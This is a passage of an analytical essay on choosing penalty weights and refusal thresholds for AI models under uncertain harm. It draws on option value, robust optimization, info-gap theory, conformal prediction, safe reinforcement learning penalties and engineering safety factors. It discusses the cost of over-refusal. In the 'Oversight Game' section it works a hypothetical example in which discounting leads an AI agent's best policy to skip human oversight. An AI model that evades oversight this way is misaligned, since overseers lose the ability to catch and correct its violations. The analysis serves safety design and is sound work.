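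Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particulars of his approach. The most useful of those ideas here is that the treatment of extreme outcomes can decide the whole analysis. Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using earthquakes. A planner works out how far buildings should be from a fault, first counting only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, then including those at 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The planner can stop once the recommended distance settles, but if it keeps growing, the result depends on the tail. A developer can do the same by raising the cap on w and seeing whether the threshold settles. It should settle quickly for requests about shoplifting, because the damage has an obvious limit, but it may not for requests about pandemic pathogens, in which case the choice of cap deserves more scrutiny than the rest of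 the calculation.

### Waiting for better information

All of these rules treat the decision as final. If the developer can learn more about w later, there may be a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. If clearing an ancient forest turns out to be a mistake, nobody can restore it the next year, so it may be better to keep the option of clearing it later. The benefit of being able to use later information is called the quasi-option value.

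Releasing an AI model for anyone to download can't be undone, because the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose that releasing it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year, followed by a 60% chance of a further benefit of 60 and a 40% chance of harm worth 80. The expected value of releasing now is 10 + 36 − 32 = 14, so release looks worthwhile if the option to wait is ignored. If a year of research would reveal which case is true, the developer could wait and release the model only in the good case, which is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. If the developer waited a year but learned nothing, release would be worth only 36 − 32 = 4. The difference between these two values, 32, is the quasi-option value, and it equals the expected harm that the information allows the developer to avoid.

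Even then, waiting isn't always right. If the first year's benefit were 40 instead of 10, releasing immediately would be worth 44 and waiting would still be worth 36. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point when defending the original argument in *Quasi-Option Value*. In their model, the value of waiting is always positive when there is something useful to learn, but it can be smaller than the benefit given up by waiting.

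According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the argument needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn together. Most refusal decisions are only partly irreversible. A company that runs its own model can change the threshold tomorrow, although it can't take back answers it has already given. Losses can also be irreversible on both sides. The OECD notes that in climate policy, money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up during a delay is irreversible too. Similarly, a sick person who gets no useful answer this year may not benefit from a better policy next year.

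The source of the information matters as much. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish "independent learning", which can happen without going ahead with a project, from "dependent learning", which requires going ahead. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for going ahead with at least part of a project. How large a part depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

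Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI, partly because they differ on how society learns about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, faster growth in the technology calls for slower adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn from real-world use, because the harms come to light sooner. The right conclusion may depend on the harm. Use by millions of people is a good way to discover that a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but it would be far better to learn before release that it can help someone start an epidemic.

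*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause in AI development for safety research with an equally long pause later. The early pause protects more of the development that follows, so waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early findings would have become outdated.

A developer whose model refuses every request of some kind learns little from its own users about what would have happened if the model had answered. Nobody reports a harm that the model didn't help cause, and the harmless users mostly go elsewhere. An overestimate of the penalty weight w can therefore go uncorrected for years. A bank that turned away every applicant from one town would likewise never find out whether they would have repaid their loans.

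For moderate harms, the developer can answer a small share of the requests and track the results. If it answers 1% of a million requests with p = 0.5%, it gives about 50 harmful answers and gets some evidence about the damage. This is also an advantage of the split that minimax regret recommends. But if most of w comes from a disaster that follows 1 harmful answer in 100,000, those 50 answers have only about a 0.05% chance of revealing it, and they would reveal it by causing the disaster. For such harms the developer has to rely on separate research, such as the laboratory trial that compared people using language models with people using only the internet. Refusing in the meantime has an option value only if someone is doing that research.

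## Robust optimization

Robust optimization extends the worst-case rule from a single unknown number, such as the penalty weight w, to designs that depend on many unknown numbers. The designer looks for the cheapest design that satisfies the constraints for every value in the uncertainty set, and doesn't have to estimate the cost of a violation. The method in effect treats violations at values inside the set as infinitely bad and ignores violations at values outside it.

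Suppose a truck can carry at most 4,000 kg and each crate weighs 20 kg, give or take 1 kg. The weight limit is the constraint, and the crates' weights are its uncertain coefficients. A planner who ignores the uncertainty loads 200 crates, and about half of such loads are too heavy.

### Protecting against fewer coincidences

*Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (Soyster, 1973) introduced the earliest version of the method. It amounts to assuming that every uncertain coefficient takes its worst value at once. Structural codes similarly apply a partial safety factor to each load and each material. In the truck example, every crate counts as 21 kg, so the truck takes 190 crates. The truck can't be overloaded as long as the 1 kg limit is right, but most of the margin guards against the very unlikely case that nearly all the crates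 are as heavy as they could be.

Researchers neglected Soyster's idea until the late 1990s, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). Ben-Tal and Nemirovski were among those who revived it. Their 1998 paper, *Robust Convex Optimization*, showed that many problems stay solvable, exactly or approximately, when the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box of possible values, where every coefficient is extreme at the same time.

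If the crates' errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, heavy crates tend to cancel light ones. An ellipsoidal set of radius Ω then requires a margin of Ω√n kg for n crates, and the chance of an overload is at most exp(−Ω²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent errors. Limiting that chance to 1% requires an Ω of about 3.03, which gives a margin of 43 kg for 200 crates, compared with 200 kg under Soyster's approach.

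Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test cases. They found that slight changes in the data could make an optimal solution violate its constraints badly. Robust solutions, which protect against such changes, were still almost optimal.

Ellipsoids have a practical drawback, which is that they turn a linear problem into a nonlinear one. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, found a way to keep it linear. The designer chooses a number Γ and plans for at most Γ of the coefficients to reach their worst values, whichever ones would do the most damage, while the rest stay at their expected values. If the n errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), even though more than Γ coefficients may move.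 For 200 coefficients and a 1% chance:

**Γ = √(2 × 200 × ln 100) ≈ 43**

For the crates, this gives the same margin as the ellipsoid. The truck can take 197 crates, so protection reduces the load by 1.5%, compared with 5% under Soyster's approach. A sharper bound in the same paper lowers the required Γ to about 34.

Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Their problem had 200 items and a limit of 4,000, and each item's weight could be off by up to 10%.

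| Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the items chosen | Price of robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 200 (full protection) | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

A small safety margin can be enough if the errors are independent, but may not be if they are correlated. Suppose that each of 200 crates is either 1 kg too heavy or 1 kg too light, with even odds. If the errors are independent, their total exceeds a margin of 43 kg about 0.1% of the time. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because damp has got into part of the shipment, the standard deviation of the total rises from 14 kg to 65 kg, and the total exceeds the margin about a quarter of the time.

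This kind of cancellation does little to reduce uncertainty about w, because a single unknown weight has no other errors to offset its own. A developer could use separate weights for questions about poisons, break-ins and pathogens, but if the same people guessed all the weights by the same method, the guesses are probably wrong in the same direction.

### Sets of probability distributions

Ordinary robust optimization treats every value in the set alike, however unlikely it is, which Kuhn and colleagues say can make it too conservative. Distributionally robust optimization replaces the set of values with a set of probability distributions. The designer chooses the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. Herbert Scarf used this approach in 1958 to decide how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. More recent versions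 start from the distribution of past data and include every distribution within some distance of it.

For small amounts of robustness, this is nearly the same as penalizing variance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use a parameter δ, where a higher δ means that the planner takes more distant distributions seriously. With relative entropy, a common measure of the distance between distributions, the result is:

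**worst-case expected reward ≈ average reward − (δ/2) × variance**

When rewards are widely spread, a small shift of probability toward the bad outcomes lowers the average a lot. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes the benefit of robust optimization as a correction for optimism, because the plan that looks best on past data usually looks better than it is.

Gotoh and colleagues found that a little robustness tends to reduce the variance of the reward much more than its average. In a portfolio of 10 assets with 50 months of data, setting δ to 3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its average by only 0.07%. In a model fitted to breast cancer data, a δ of 0.2 reduced variance by 33% and slightly improved the average. They prove that this pattern holds generally when δ is small and rewards are concave, meaning that each extra gain is worth less than the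 one before. Their experiments suggest that as δ grows, the average falls faster and variance hardly improves.

However, the distributions in their model only reweight outcomes already in the data. If none of the 50 months contained a market crash, every distribution in the set assigns a crash zero probability. This is a serious limitation for a planner mainly worried about something that has never happened.

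Sets based on the Wasserstein distance avoid this problem. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so the sets can include outcomes that nobody has seen. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives an exact formula for the worst-case variance in a set of radius ε. For a single asset, it is (σ + ε)², where σ is the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 5 and a radius of 2, the worst-case variance is 49 instead of 25. The planner can now allow for an unprecedented crash, but has to choose its size by setting the radius.

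### Info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim described in a 2001 book, is meant to spare the planner from choosing the size of the uncertainty set. The planner supplies a best guess and a minimum acceptable result, then works out for each option how wrong the guess could be before the result becomes unacceptable. The best option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

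Suppose a developer guesses that w is 99 and must decide whether to answer requests with a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Answering has an expected loss of 0.005w, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.995. If the developer will accept a loss of at most 0.8, refusing is never acceptable, while answering is acceptable until w reaches 160, which is 61 above the guess. Info-gap therefore favors answering. If the developer will accept a loss of 1, answering is acceptable until w reaches 200, but refusing is acceptable at any w, so info-gap favors refusing. The theory doesn't need a range for w, but a small change in the acceptable loss can reverse which option it favors.

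Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's best-known critic, argues in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that it ignores the uncertainty it is supposed to handle. He proved that info-gap, which Ben-Haim had presented as radically different from existing theories, is a special case of the worst-case rule, applied only near the guess. The tolerated error is the same however far the possible values extend beyond that area. With a limit of 0.8 in the example above, answering tolerates an error of 61 whether w could be as high as 200 or 2 million. Yet when uncertainty is severe, the guess is likely to be substantially wrong, and the area around it is a poor guide to the rest.

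Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor choosing between two assets. If the investor guesses that they will be worth 16 and 14 per unit, and needs at least 10, info-gap recommends a 60/40 split with a robustness score of 7.2. If the guesses are 20 and 20, it recommends an even split with a score of 14.1. An investor with no reason to trust one pair of guesses over the other has no reason to prefer either split, even though one has a higher score. Sniedovich's review of another info-gap paper, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), shows that info-gap can rank a decision that meets the requirement over most of the possible values below one that fails over most of them, because the second does better near the guess.

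Info-gap's defenders, quoted in a 2010 entry in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, reply that the theory is meant for situations where we don't know how wrong the best estimate can be, and that even someone who knows the worst case may not want to design for it. These are reasonable objections to planning for the worst case, but they don't make the values near a poor guess more informative. The most useful result of the analysis is the point at which the decision stops being acceptable, as in "Answering is acceptable until w reaches 160." That point doesn't depend on the developer's guess, and finding it is close to an ordinary break-even calculation.

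### The weight returns as the size of the set

Robust optimization doesn't require the designer to choose a penalty weight, but the size of the uncertainty set implies one. In Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem, raising Γ, which controls the size of the set, from 14.1 to 36.8 gives up 51 units of value and lowers the bound on the probability of a violation by 17 percentage points. If we treat the bounds as actual probabilities, this increase is worthwhile when a violation costs more than about 300 units. Raising Γ to 59.4 gives up another 50 units but lowers the bound by only 0.57 points, so a violation would have to cost more than about 8,800 units, which is more than the total value of the knapsack. Full protection is worthwhile only if a violation costs more than about 9.5 million units.

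A designer who doesn't know whether a violation would cost 1,000 units or 100,000 can't tell whether to set Γ at 36.8 or raise it to 59.4. Choosing Γ because 1% sounds like a suitably small risk makes that decision without considering the cost of a violation.

The same thing happens in more general problems. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, study sets centered on a forecast, where the radius θ is the largest forecast error the design must withstand. When only the objective is uncertain, and under standard mathematical conditions, they show that optimizing against the worst case in the set is equivalent to minimizing:

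**τ + kθ**

Here τ is a target cost, and k is the most by which the actual cost can exceed the target per unit of forecast error. The radius θ is therefore a weight on fragility, much like a penalty coefficient in an objective. At the best solution, k is also the marginal cost of enlarging the set. Zhao and colleagues show that the marginal cost of reliability is k divided by the density of forecast errors at the edge of the set. Large errors are usually rare, so the density there is low, and the last fraction of a percent of reliability can add a great deal to the cost.

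If the weight w is itself uncertain, choosing an uncertainty set for it amounts to choosing a single weight, because the worst-case rule uses only the largest value in the set.

### Checking a set against data

Supporters of robust optimization can reply that a set is still better than a weight because people can test the set against data. If a shop's planner says that demand will be within 100 units of the forecast on 95% of days, anyone can check by counting the days when it was, but no such count can settle whether running out of stock is 10 times or 100 times as bad as having too much.

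Conformal prediction makes this check precise. The planner sets aside some past cases, measures how far the forecast was from the truth in each, and sorts the errors by size. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest error. In general, for n cases and a target α, it is the error at rank (n + 1)α, rounded up. The next case then has at least a 95% chance of falling within the radius, whatever the distribution of errors, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a knapsack problem, sets built this way gave 23% to 98% more value than two other data-driven robust methods, and nearly as much as using the forecast without protection.

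The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares several families of sets and finds that the most efficient one depends on the kind of deviation the planner wants to guard against. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, use data to learn a shape that suits the decision. Since a set fitted to one batch of data may look more reliable than it is, they recalibrate it on a separate batch. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) selects the directions in which protection is most useful, but the set's radius still has to meet a prescribed coverage level.

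Zhou and Zhu (2025) object in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* that people often pick a conventional level such as 95% without considering how much regret it brings. For each set size, their method estimates the average regret and how often the truth falls outside the set. In four kinds of test problem, three standard ways of choosing a 95% set rarely missed the truth but had high regret. Seeing the whole trade-off helps a planner choose, but the planner must still decide how much regret to accept for fewer misses, which is again a choice of weight.

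The check works well for a shop with years of sales records but less well for rare events. With 99 past cases and a target of 99.9%, the conformal rule calls for the error ranked 100th, which doesn't exist, so the set becomes infinite. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 cases, and limiting the chance of failure to one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A set with 95% coverage overall might cover 99% of ordinary cases but only 59% of the hardest tenth. Zhao and colleagues note that without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee the coverage in every context. The exchangeability assumption is also a problem when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. Attackers look for inputs unlike those the designer has tested, so coverage of past attacks may be a poor guide to coverage of the next one.

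Even with plenty of representative data, a guarantee about expected loss can depend on how bad the worst violation could be. Zhou and Zhu's method assumes that losses have a known maximum B, and with n past cases its upper bound on the expected loss can't fall below about B/(n + 1). Suppose the worst harmful answer would be as bad as a million over-refusals, and a developer has checked 9,999 answers without finding any harm. The bound on the expected loss from answering is still 100 over-refusals, while the loss from refusing is at most one. The developer would need about a million harmless cases to bring the bound down to one, and ten times as many if the worst case were ten times as bad. Zhou and Zhu found that replacing B with the largest loss in the data did little damage in their tests, but that loss is zero when the data contain no harmful answers.

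## Large penalties in optimization and reinforcement learning

A designer who can't estimate the penalty weight might choose one that is certain to be large enough. In some problems this doesn't make the design any less useful, because every weight above a certain point leads to the same design. In others, each increase makes the design a little less useful. Which case applies depends mainly on whether the designer can rule out violations completely.

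### Exact penalties

Suppose a designer wants to maximize x while x stays at or below 1. For example, x might be the speed of a machine, as a fraction of the speed at which it starts to break. Instead of imposing the limit directly, the designer can charge a penalty of w for each unit by which x exceeds 1, and maximize:

**x − w × max(0, x − 1)**

Each extra unit of x beyond the limit gains 1 and loses w. If w is below 1, increasing x further is always a net gain. If w is above 1, passing the limit is always a net loss, so the best x is 1 whether w is 2 or 2 million. Mathematicians call the penalty in this second case exact, because it gives the same answer as the limit itself.

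The critical weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. Here a limit of 2 would allow an x of 2, so the multiplier is 1. To choose a large enough weight, the designer therefore has to know how much breaking the limit would improve the objective, but not how much harm it would do. The improvement is often easier to estimate. For example, a factory owner may know how much a faster machine would earn without knowing how much harm an accident would do.

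The gain can still be hard to bound in a complicated system. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, designed a controller for a biofuel fermenter, with a penalty for letting the acid levels leave a set range. The weight has to exceed the largest multiplier in any state from which the controller could have respected the limits, but those states often have no explicit description. They mention, as one practical option, using the largest weight that doesn't cause numerical problems. The theory sets no upper limit on the weight, but in practice the computer can't detect changes in the ordinary objective if the weight is too large.

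The shape of the penalty matters too. If the designer sets the penalty for exceeding the limit at w(x − 1)², the best x is 1 + 1/(2w), which is 1.05 at a weight of 10 and 1.0005 at 1,000. The best x never reaches 1, however large the weight, because the square of a small excess is tiny. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) nevertheless use a squared penalty in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* to train agents that explore as widely as possible within limits. Its smoothness helps them prove that training converges, and they accept a small violation in return.

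### Adding noise

Now suppose that the machine doesn't run at exactly the chosen speed. Its actual speed is x plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so no setting rules out a violation. Raising x still gains 1 per unit, but it costs w per unit whenever the actual speed is over the limit. The best x is where these balance:

**chance of violation = 1/w**

Weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 give an x of about 0.87, 0.77 and 0.69. Raising the weight now always lowers x further, so excess caution causes a loss. The loss grows slowly, however, because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Even a weight of a million only lowers x to 0.52.

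In this example, guessing too high is better than guessing too low. If the true weight is 100, a designer who uses 1,000 loses 0.045 units compared with the best choice, and one who uses 10 loses 0.34, about seven times as much.

Heavier-tailed noise requires a larger safety margin. The third column below uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extreme values, scaled to the same standard deviation. The last column uses the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which Paulson and colleagues rely on because it holds for noise of any shape. Under this inequality, the chance of an error of at least a is at most σ²/(σ² + a²), where σ is the standard deviation. Setting this bound equal to 1/w gives a safety margin of at most σ√(w − 1).

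| Weight | Best x with normal noise | Best x with heavy-tailed noise | Lowest possible best x for noise of any shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.41 | −2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | −5.0 | −99 |

If x = 0 means leaving the machine off, a negative number means the designer shouldn't run it. With the heavy-tailed noise and a true weight of 100, using a weight of 1,000 loses 0.22 units and using 10 loses 0.42. Guessing too high still loses less, but only by a factor of about two. A designer with a few hundred measurements would also struggle to tell which column applies, because the columns differ most at errors too rare to appear in the data.

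### Penalties that are sufficient for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers often try to make agents safe by subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails, for instance when a robot falls over. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when such a penalty produces an agent that avoids failure and also does as well as any safe agent could.

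Their theorem covers systems without randomness. The agent must start somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever, and once failure has become inevitable, it must happen within some maximum time T. A finite penalty is then sufficient, and any larger one works equally well. In continuous time, the sufficient penalty is:

**(Rτ − V) × e^(T/τ) − Rτ**

Here τ measures how far ahead the agent looks, so a reward at time τ counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. R is the highest rate of reward the agent can earn once failure is inevitable, and V is the value of the best safe behavior from the worst safe starting point.

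Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf. A badly designed reward gives the robot −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but +1 per unit of time while it falls off the edge. The robot breaks when it hits the floor. If τ is 1 and the fall also takes 1 unit of time, a penalty of about 4.4 for breaking is enough to keep the robot on the shelf. If the fall takes 5 units, the penalty has to be about 295, and if it takes 10, about 44,000. The penalty has to grow, even though the damage is the same, because the agent gives less weight to a penalty that comes later. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, in this case leaving the shelf.

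How large the penalty must be also depends on the ordinary reward. In a second example, a simulated satellite had to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for reaching the right orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned up to 1 per step for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect that reward on the way to a crash.

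Although the theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be best in practice. An agent trained with an enormous penalty may explore too little to learn its task, and the calculations can become numerically unstable. But the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. The theorem doesn't cover agents that use neural networks, where changing the estimated value of an unsafe state can also change the estimates for safe ones.

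Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a similar theorem for a setting with randomness. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks for help, while a person either trusts it or oversees it. Asking and overseeing each have a small cost. If every unsafe policy (a policy being a rule for choosing actions) leads to a violation with probability at least η, they show that the best policies are all safe when the penalty exceeds:

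**(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η)**

The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. With a γ of 0.99 and costs of 0.1 each, the penalty has to exceed 20 if unsafe policies always lead to a violation, and 20,000 if they may do so only once in 1,000 runs.

The condition on η is hard to meet. A policy that takes an unsafe action once in a million runs is still unsafe, and if the agent can choose its probabilities freely, unsafe policies can have arbitrarily small chances of a violation, so η is zero and no finite penalty is sufficient. The same applies to refusing requests. If every request is either perfectly harmless or at least 0.1% likely to be harmful, all weights above 999 lead to the same refusals. But if some requests have a 0.01% chance of being harmful and others 0.001%, raising the weight further leads to more refusals.

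Overman and Bayati's proof also has a gap, because it counts every violation in full even though the agent discounts later ones. Suppose overseeing the first step lowers the agent's total reward by 0.2, and skipping it leads to an unavoidable violation 1,000 steps later. Under the formula, any penalty above 20 is enough. But at a discount factor of 0.99, even a penalty of 50 is discounted to about 0.002, so the best policy is to skip the oversight. Discounting has the same effect in the example of the long fall from the shelf.

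### Fixing a budget instead of a weight

A fixed penalty also works badly when the designer accepts some risk. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can either stay safe forever or take an action that earns a reward of 1 and then causes a failure. The designer allows it to take that action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10 the agent always takes it, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, so it may take the action any fraction of the time.

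The usual alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer sets a budget for violations and the agent earns as much reward as it can within it. Many algorithms for this problem adjust the weight during training:

**new weight = old weight + step size × (measured cost − budget)**

The penalty weight rises when the agent goes over budget and falls when it stays under, but never below zero, so the designer no longer has to guess the weight.

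*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes problems with both fixed penalties and self-adjusting weights. Fixed penalties need careful tuning, and a badly tuned one makes the agent either too conservative or persistently unsafe. Self-adjusting weights react late. The agent breaks the limit while the weight is still low, and the weight may then rise so high that the agent becomes too cautious, so training swings back and forth. Wolf and colleagues cite this delay as one reason to prefer penalties.

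CSPO adds a correction that applies only when the agent is over budget and depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the agent's behavior. Belouadah and colleagues tested it on nine simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25. On a task with a four-legged robot, CSPO earned a reward of 3,232 at a cost of 24.5. EPO, which uses adaptive penalties, earned 2,755, about 15% less, at a cost of only 13.9. IPO, another penalty method, went over budget at 26.6. CSPO could also be too cautious. On HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running robot, it earned 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while a rival method earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

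Agents can also break limits because they misunderstand their surroundings. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) presents CAP, a method for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. CAP raises the predicted cost of an action when the model is uncertain about what the action will do. For small problems, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough increase keeps the agent within its cost limit throughout training, with high probability. But that increase is often so large that no plan meets the limit, so in practice they scale it down and adjust the scale after each episode, using the same kind of rule as above.

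In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP earned nearly as much reward as an agent that knew the true environment, and CAP never went over budget. The fixed scales all led to violations, and those above zero also earned less than CAP. The same fixed scale was too lax in some grids and too strict in others, which suggests that no single value would have worked well in all of them.

The results were more mixed in harder simulations. On a version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes. In a car-racing game where no skidding was allowed, it skidded in 93 of 200. With the scale fixed at 10, the agents in both simulations were too cautious to learn the task. A standard method with a self-adjusting weight stopped skidding in the racing game after a million steps of training, but it scored −3.2, lower than the 3.9 scored by choosing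 actions at random.

The designer still has to choose the budget. Ma and colleagues set the HalfCheetah limit at half the speed of an agent trained without a limit, and Belouadah and colleagues used a budget of 25 for every task in their main comparison. Both are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but neither comes from an estimate of harm. Choosing the budget also amounts to choosing the weight. In the noisy-machine example, a budget of one violation in 100 runs gives the same x as a weight of 100.

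People can check a budget against data, as they can an uncertainty set, but not when violations are very rare. The algorithm also has little to learn from in that case. If the budget allows one violation in a million runs, a self-adjusting weight drifts down slowly during every run without a violation, even when the system is much more dangerous than the budget allows. The first clear sign that the weight is too low may be a disaster.

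### Inverse reward design

So far, the agent has treated the designer's reward and penalties as correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. The agent therefore assumes that the stated reward leads to good behavior in those situations, but not that it is right in new ones.

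The agent starts with a range of possible true rewards and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. A possible reward becomes more probable if the behavior produced by the stated reward would have scored well on it in the training environment. The agent then plans cautiously, as in robust optimization, by choosing the route with the best worst-case result across a sample of the plausible rewards.

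"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for training maps with grass, dirt and a target, but the agent then had to cross maps that also contained lava. The reward therefore gave no evidence about whether lava was good or bad. An agent that followed the stated reward literally would cross lava when convenient, while the agent using inverse reward design tended to go around it. The designer didn't have to think of lava or choose a penalty for it.

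The same caution can stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, each step costs 0.1, and the agent considers values from −50 to 50 plausible for an unfamiliar kind of ground. A 10-step route across that ground scores −41 in the worst case, and a 20-step detour around it scores 8, so the agent takes the detour. If every route crosses the unfamiliar ground, the agent's best plan is to stay where it is and score 0, even if the ground is harmless, such as a new kind of paving.

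If the agent instead considered only values from −5 to 5 plausible, the direct route would score at least 4 and the agent would cross. As with any uncertainty set, the result depends on the range, which the designer has to choose without knowing what the agent will encounter. If someone is there to answer, an agent that can ask about the paving has a better option than staying put.

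## Safety factors in engineering

Structural engineers used safety factors long before robust optimization existed, and they have adjusted them as they gained experience. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should be able to carry twice the largest load its designers expect.

### Where the numbers came from

Builders have probably always added some extra strength, but *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces numerical safety factors only to the second half of the 19th century. The earliest use of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from an 1858 engineering manual by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

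The Federal Aviation Administration's *Factor of safety* (2023) requires large passenger aircraft to have a safety factor of 1.5 on the "limit load", the highest load that designers expect in service. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, describes how that number arose. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2.0. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, after observing that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. Zipay and colleagues say the number has no single origin.

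The safety factor for American boilers and pressure vessels has fallen twice. *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017) reprints a history of these changes by the engineers Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) gives a similar account of the factor for reinforcing steel in Britain.

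| Structure | Safety factor | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aircraft | 2.0 in the early 1920s, then 1.5 from the 1930s | Aircraft with a factor of 1.5 were flying safely |
| US boilers and pressure vessels (breaking strength) | 5, then 4 during the Second World War, then 3.5 in the late 1990s | Wartime need to save steel; later, better technology and foreign competition |
| Reinforcing steel in Britain | 2.0, then 1.6 to 1.8 in 1939, then 1.7 after the war | Steel shortage; afterwards, the lower values seemed reasonable |
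| US spacecraft | 1.4 instead of 1.5 | Less weight |

When the boiler committees lowered the safety factor from 4 to 3.5, they cited half a century of improvements in analysis, welding and inspection, and a long record of safe operation. They also had a commercial reason, which was that American manufacturers often had to use more steel than their foreign competitors. Many foreign codes set limits only from the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently, with no separate factor on the stress at which it breaks. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board does not let owners of older vessels use the new limits. That is consistent with the technical reasons for the change, since older vessels were built without the later improvements in welding.

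In both wartime cases, engineers lowered the factor because steel was scarce and never fully restored it. This suggests that the original factor was higher than necessary, though a good record after a cut is weak evidence when failures are rare. If a lower factor raised the failure rate from 1 to 4 in a million a year, 100,000 vessels would have about four failures in a decade instead of one, and a committee could easily attribute the difference to bad luck.

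The spacecraft factor, 1.4, is the least related to the severity of a failure. It comes from a study of a booster for the X-20, a military spaceplane, which combined it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA later accepted 1.4 without the 1.1. In the 1990s, engineers from NASA's crewed and robotic programs agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures in both, because a lower factor would have saved too little weight to justify the added risk. Losing a crew is much worse than losing a probe, so a factor based on severity would presumably have differed between the two programs.

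### What a safety factor covers

Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to compensate for:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw;
- material weaker than the designer foresaw;
- imperfect theory of how the part fails;
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

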